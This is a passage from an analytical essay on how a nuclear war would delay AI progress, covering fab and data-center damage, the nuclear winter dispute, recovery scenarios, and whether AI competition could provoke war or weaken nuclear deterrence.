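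Very little of that output goes into AI. Neither country makes leading AI chips, and together they have a small share of the world's AI data centers. India trains many software engineers, but those who work at the leading AI labs mostly live elsewhere. If the damage stayed in the region, the direct delay would probably be a few weeks at most, plus any delay from a financial panic. The National Academies warn that even a limited war might disrupt global trade and finance.

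Smoke from the burning cities could do much more harm. Progressive Hub's *The nuclear-armed states must eliminate their nuclear arsenals before they eliminate us* quotes a 2023 statement by the editors of many medical journals that a war with hundreds of weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine. A 2025 editorial, *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, says that two billion could starve if countries used 2% of the world's arsenal on cities.

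A famine would threaten chipmaking because fabs can't run for long if their technicians are hungry or have left to look for food. The main chipmaking countries import much of their food, and Taiwan grows only about a third of the calories it consumes. Its government could outbid poorer countries for grain, with terrible results for those countries, but it could only buy what others were willing to sell, and many governments would probably ban food exports.

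### The dispute over nuclear winter

A nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings kilometers away. If enough of a city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm that drives smoke high into the atmosphere. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere, where no rain falls, can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the black soot, which heats the air around it and rises further, while the ground below gets darker and colder. In one set of simulations from 2022, the average global temperature dropped by about 7°C in the first month.

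Scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons think it unlikely. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their own interests, since the prospect of nuclear winter makes a first strike look suicidal. But the civilian researchers aren't politically neutral either, and Ross accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

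The National Academies reviewed the evidence and largely avoided taking a side. Researchers don't know well enough what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove on the way up. Some older studies also assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, when they would more likely fire about half. A United Nations panel is due to publish its assessment in 2027.

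The famine estimates depend on further assumptions. The medical editors wrote that a war between the United States and Russia could kill 200 million people or more in the near term, and that the nuclear winter could kill five to six billion. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the best-known model of such a famine assumes that all food trade stops and that people adapt very little. The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War* relies on the same kind of modeling for its claim that more than 200 million Americans would starve after a war 7,000 miles away.

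That last number is hard to believe as a forecast. Americans use most of their corn for animal feed and fuel, and a government facing famine could have people eat much of it instead. But there might not be much corn to eat. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated corn growth at 38,572 locations and found that the worst of six hypothetical wars would cut annual world production by up to 87%, Gizmodo reports. Planting varieties suited to the cold would reduce the loss by at most 10%, according to ScienceAlert, although harvests in the Southern Hemisphere would recover sooner.

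A nuclear war's effect on AI progress would depend as much on its climate effects, which are disputed, as on how many data centers burned. If little soot reached the stratosphere, several rich countries could come through a large war with their farms, factories and universities still working. If the most severe estimates are right, most of humanity would die within a few years, and hardly anyone would be working on AI.

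### A large exchange

Blouin and colleagues also model a Russian attack on the United States with 2,030 warheads and assume similar damage in Russia. Industrial output falls by about 58% in each country and by at least 20% worldwide. EMP attacks, a financial collapse or strikes on other NATO members would increase the losses.

American data centers hold 72% of the world's AI compute. If they lost the same 58%, the world would lose about 42% of its AI compute, which growth at the peacetime rate would replace in eight months. The 58% includes output lost because suppliers failed, so the share of data centers destroyed would be lower. But many of the surviving sites would have no electricity, and growth would be far from normal.

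The effect of a nuclear attack on American AI development would depend heavily on the targets. American missile silos are mostly on the northern Great Plains, far from the main AI companies. An attack limited to the silos would spare most data centers, although fallout would drift over some. An attack on cities would hit the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Phoenix, where TSMC makes chips. The data centers of Northern Virginia are next to Washington, so an attack on the American government would probably cut their power.

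China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than Russia, but the AI industry has few important sites. A few dozen data centers hold most American AI compute, and very few factories make or package leading AI chips. China could therefore destroy most of the industry with a fraction of its arsenal. In a war that began over Taiwan, the island's fabs would probably have stopped before any nuclear strike.

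A war between Russia and NATO might spare the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea but damage their equipment suppliers in Europe. ASML, which makes their lithography machines, is in the Netherlands, and the mirrors for its best machines come from Germany. Both countries are NATO members. The factories could keep running for a time, but expanding production or moving to a better process could become impossible for years.

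Hiring wouldn't quickly replace the specialists lost in a nuclear war, because a bomb kills whole teams, along with the colleagues who would have trained their successors. Teams might recover quickly by hiring after a pandemic, since a disease that killed a tenth of researchers would leave every team with most of its members.

Private investment would probably stop in the countries at war, because neither contracts nor the currency would be reliable. Governments would then decide who got the remaining electricity, fuel and spare parts. They would have to put water, hospitals and food ahead of AI training runs.

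### Fast and slow recoveries

Suppose a war destroys 90% of the compute available to AI developers and stops all growth for three years. If compute then triples every year, as in the earlier illustration, AI progress ends up about five years behind. If compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, a milestone that before the war was two years away is reached about 18 years late. The table shows different losses, all with the same three-year stop.

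| Compute destroyed | Yearly growth afterwards | Delay for a milestone two years away |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3-fold | 7 years |
| 90% | 3-fold | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.3-fold | 18 years |
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 12 years |
| None | 1.3-fold | 9 years |

A war that destroyed no compute but left it growing slowly would therefore delay AI longer than a war that destroyed 99% of compute but allowed a fast recovery. The speed of recovery matters more than the amount destroyed, so fabs and their suppliers are more important than data centers.

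Both growth rates are assumptions, not forecasts. Tripling compute every year would require a chip industry in about the same condition as today's and customers rich enough to buy its chips. Even 1.3-fold annual growth, which doubles compute about every two and a half years, might be too fast for a ruined economy. If compute grew by 10% a year, the same milestone would come 48 years late. Better algorithms would shorten all these delays.

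### Whether AI development would resume

Some people think a large nuclear war would stop AI progress for decades or longer. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and only a market of hundreds of millions of customers can repay that investment. A poorer world with a few billion fewer people might be unable to support one, even if people still knew how to build it.

Others expect a delay of years, because papers, code and trained models exist in so many places. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the smaller ones run on a laptop. In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) thinks a nuclear war probably wouldn't save humanity from dangerous AI, because most people would survive and most technological progress would remain, even though the economy would be set back quite a way.

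Writers on the collapse of civilizations have mainly asked whether humanity would survive and rebuild its industry. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that it probably would, even after losing 99% of its people, though he worries that earlier generations have burned the coal that was easiest to mine. Recovery after the Second World War was fast. West German industry returned to its prewar output about five years after the surrender. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the typical bombed Japanese city regained its former relative size within 15 years.

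But Germany and Japan could get food, fuel and machines from an undamaged United States. After a war between the largest powers, there might be no country able to provide such help. German and Japanese factories also used technology that many people understood. Knowledge that only a few specialists have, like much of TSMC's, is easier to lose. When the Greek palaces burned around 1200 BC, the small class of scribes who worked in them disappeared, and the Greeks did without writing for about 400 years. Even in peacetime, American weapons makers forgot how to produce Fogbank, a material for their own nuclear warheads, and needed years to work it out again.

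Hardly any of this literature is about AI. Blouin and colleagues estimate industrial output as a whole, without separating chips from steel. Historical collapses can't show how a society would use surviving AI models either, because no earlier society had anything like them. A model that could explain how to repair an electrical transformer or make fertilizer might speed up the recovery, if someone could power the computer.

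AI development might also move to countries outside the war. If the United States and Russia fought, China would still have its data centers and its own, weaker chip industry. India, Japan and the Gulf states also have data centers and engineers. In a nuclear winter, Australia, Argentina and Brazil would have the best chance of feeding themselves, but none of them makes advanced chips. They could keep existing models running and improve them a little, but would then have to wait for imported chips.

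The surviving governments might prioritize AI for military reasons. Cotton-Barratt expects them to be more fearful and hostile than before, with more reason to rush for powerful AI and less patience for caution. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that a war between great powers could increase technological competition and make cooperation on safety harder. A government could act on such fears immediately if it still had plenty of chips and a working grid, but would struggle to if its cities had burned.

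A delay to AI progress of about five years seems reasonable for a war that leaves most of the chip industry standing and causes little cooling. If the war destroyed the main fabs and ASML, a delay of 10 to 20 years looks more likely. After a severe nuclear winter, nobody can say with any confidence whether AI would return in 30 years or 200.

### How rapid AI progress could lead to war

AI progress could itself make nuclear war more likely. Cotton-Barratt bases this argument on the political scientist James Fearon's analysis of why rational governments fight, even though both sides could save lives and money by settling on the likely outcome in advance. One reason is that they can't trust each other to keep a promise. If a country is about to build AI that would let it dominate the world, its rivals would gain from an agreement to share power. But they couldn't enforce the agreement once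 the AI existed, so they might attack before it is built.

Another reason is secrecy, because each government knows less about what the others have when technology changes quickly. One may attack because it wrongly believes it is ahead or wrongly fears it is about to fall hopelessly behind. Cotton-Barratt also expects leaders to make more mistakes when new weapons arrive faster than anyone can work out their implications.

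*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds some more specific dangers. AI could help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. Swarms of autonomous drones could also weaken deterrence. And if armed forces rely on AI for advice, the AI might recommend escalation, or an enemy might manipulate it.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems already add to the danger of nuclear war by speeding up crises and giving leaders more information than they can absorb.

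An attack on a rival's AI project could also start a war. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. The sabotage would start with covert and cyber operations and, if those failed, escalate to destroying data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and thought it could be stable, much like nuclear deterrence.

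The threat may be weaker than it sounds. In one simulation of such strikes, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. Destroying even 90% of a country's AI compute had little lasting effect, because so many new chips were on the way. Destroying the fabs early on delayed AI far more, which agrees with the table above. But a government could cancel much of the delay by giving the surviving chips to its leading laboratory. The simulation assumes that the attacked country keeps building data centers at the planned rate, so it doesn't describe a country in a nuclear war. An attacker would still have to hit dozens of sites inside a nuclear-armed state and risk nuclear retaliation.

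### Why deterrence may hold

Nuclear deterrence works as long as a country can strike back after a surprise attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubt that advanced AI would easily take that ability away. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. The weapons use old, simple technology and aren't connected to a network that an AI could hack directly. Sound travels badly through rough seawater, which limits how well anyone can track a submarine, and better software can't change that.

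An attacker would also need to be almost certain of success, since even a few surviving missiles could destroy the attacker's largest cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* describes such certainty as extremely hard to reach, even with much better AI. It presents a cyberattack on the links between leaders and their weapons as the most plausible way to try. The cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to find the remaining launchers. But nobody can test one on a real nuclear network without risking a war, so the attacker couldn't know beforehand whether it would work.

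Nuclear experts seem to find this reassuring too. When Williams and colleagues asked how various events would affect the danger, the median participant didn't change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. But the participants answered in 2024, when AI was much less capable, and probably weren't imagining an AI that could do the work of thousands of weapons scientists.

Deterrence could also survive in a more dangerous form. Goldstein and Salib expect a government that feared a disarming attack to protect its ability to retaliate. It might let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone keeps signaling it to wait. Either would discourage a surprise attack but make it easier for a mistake or a single rogue officer to start a nuclear war.
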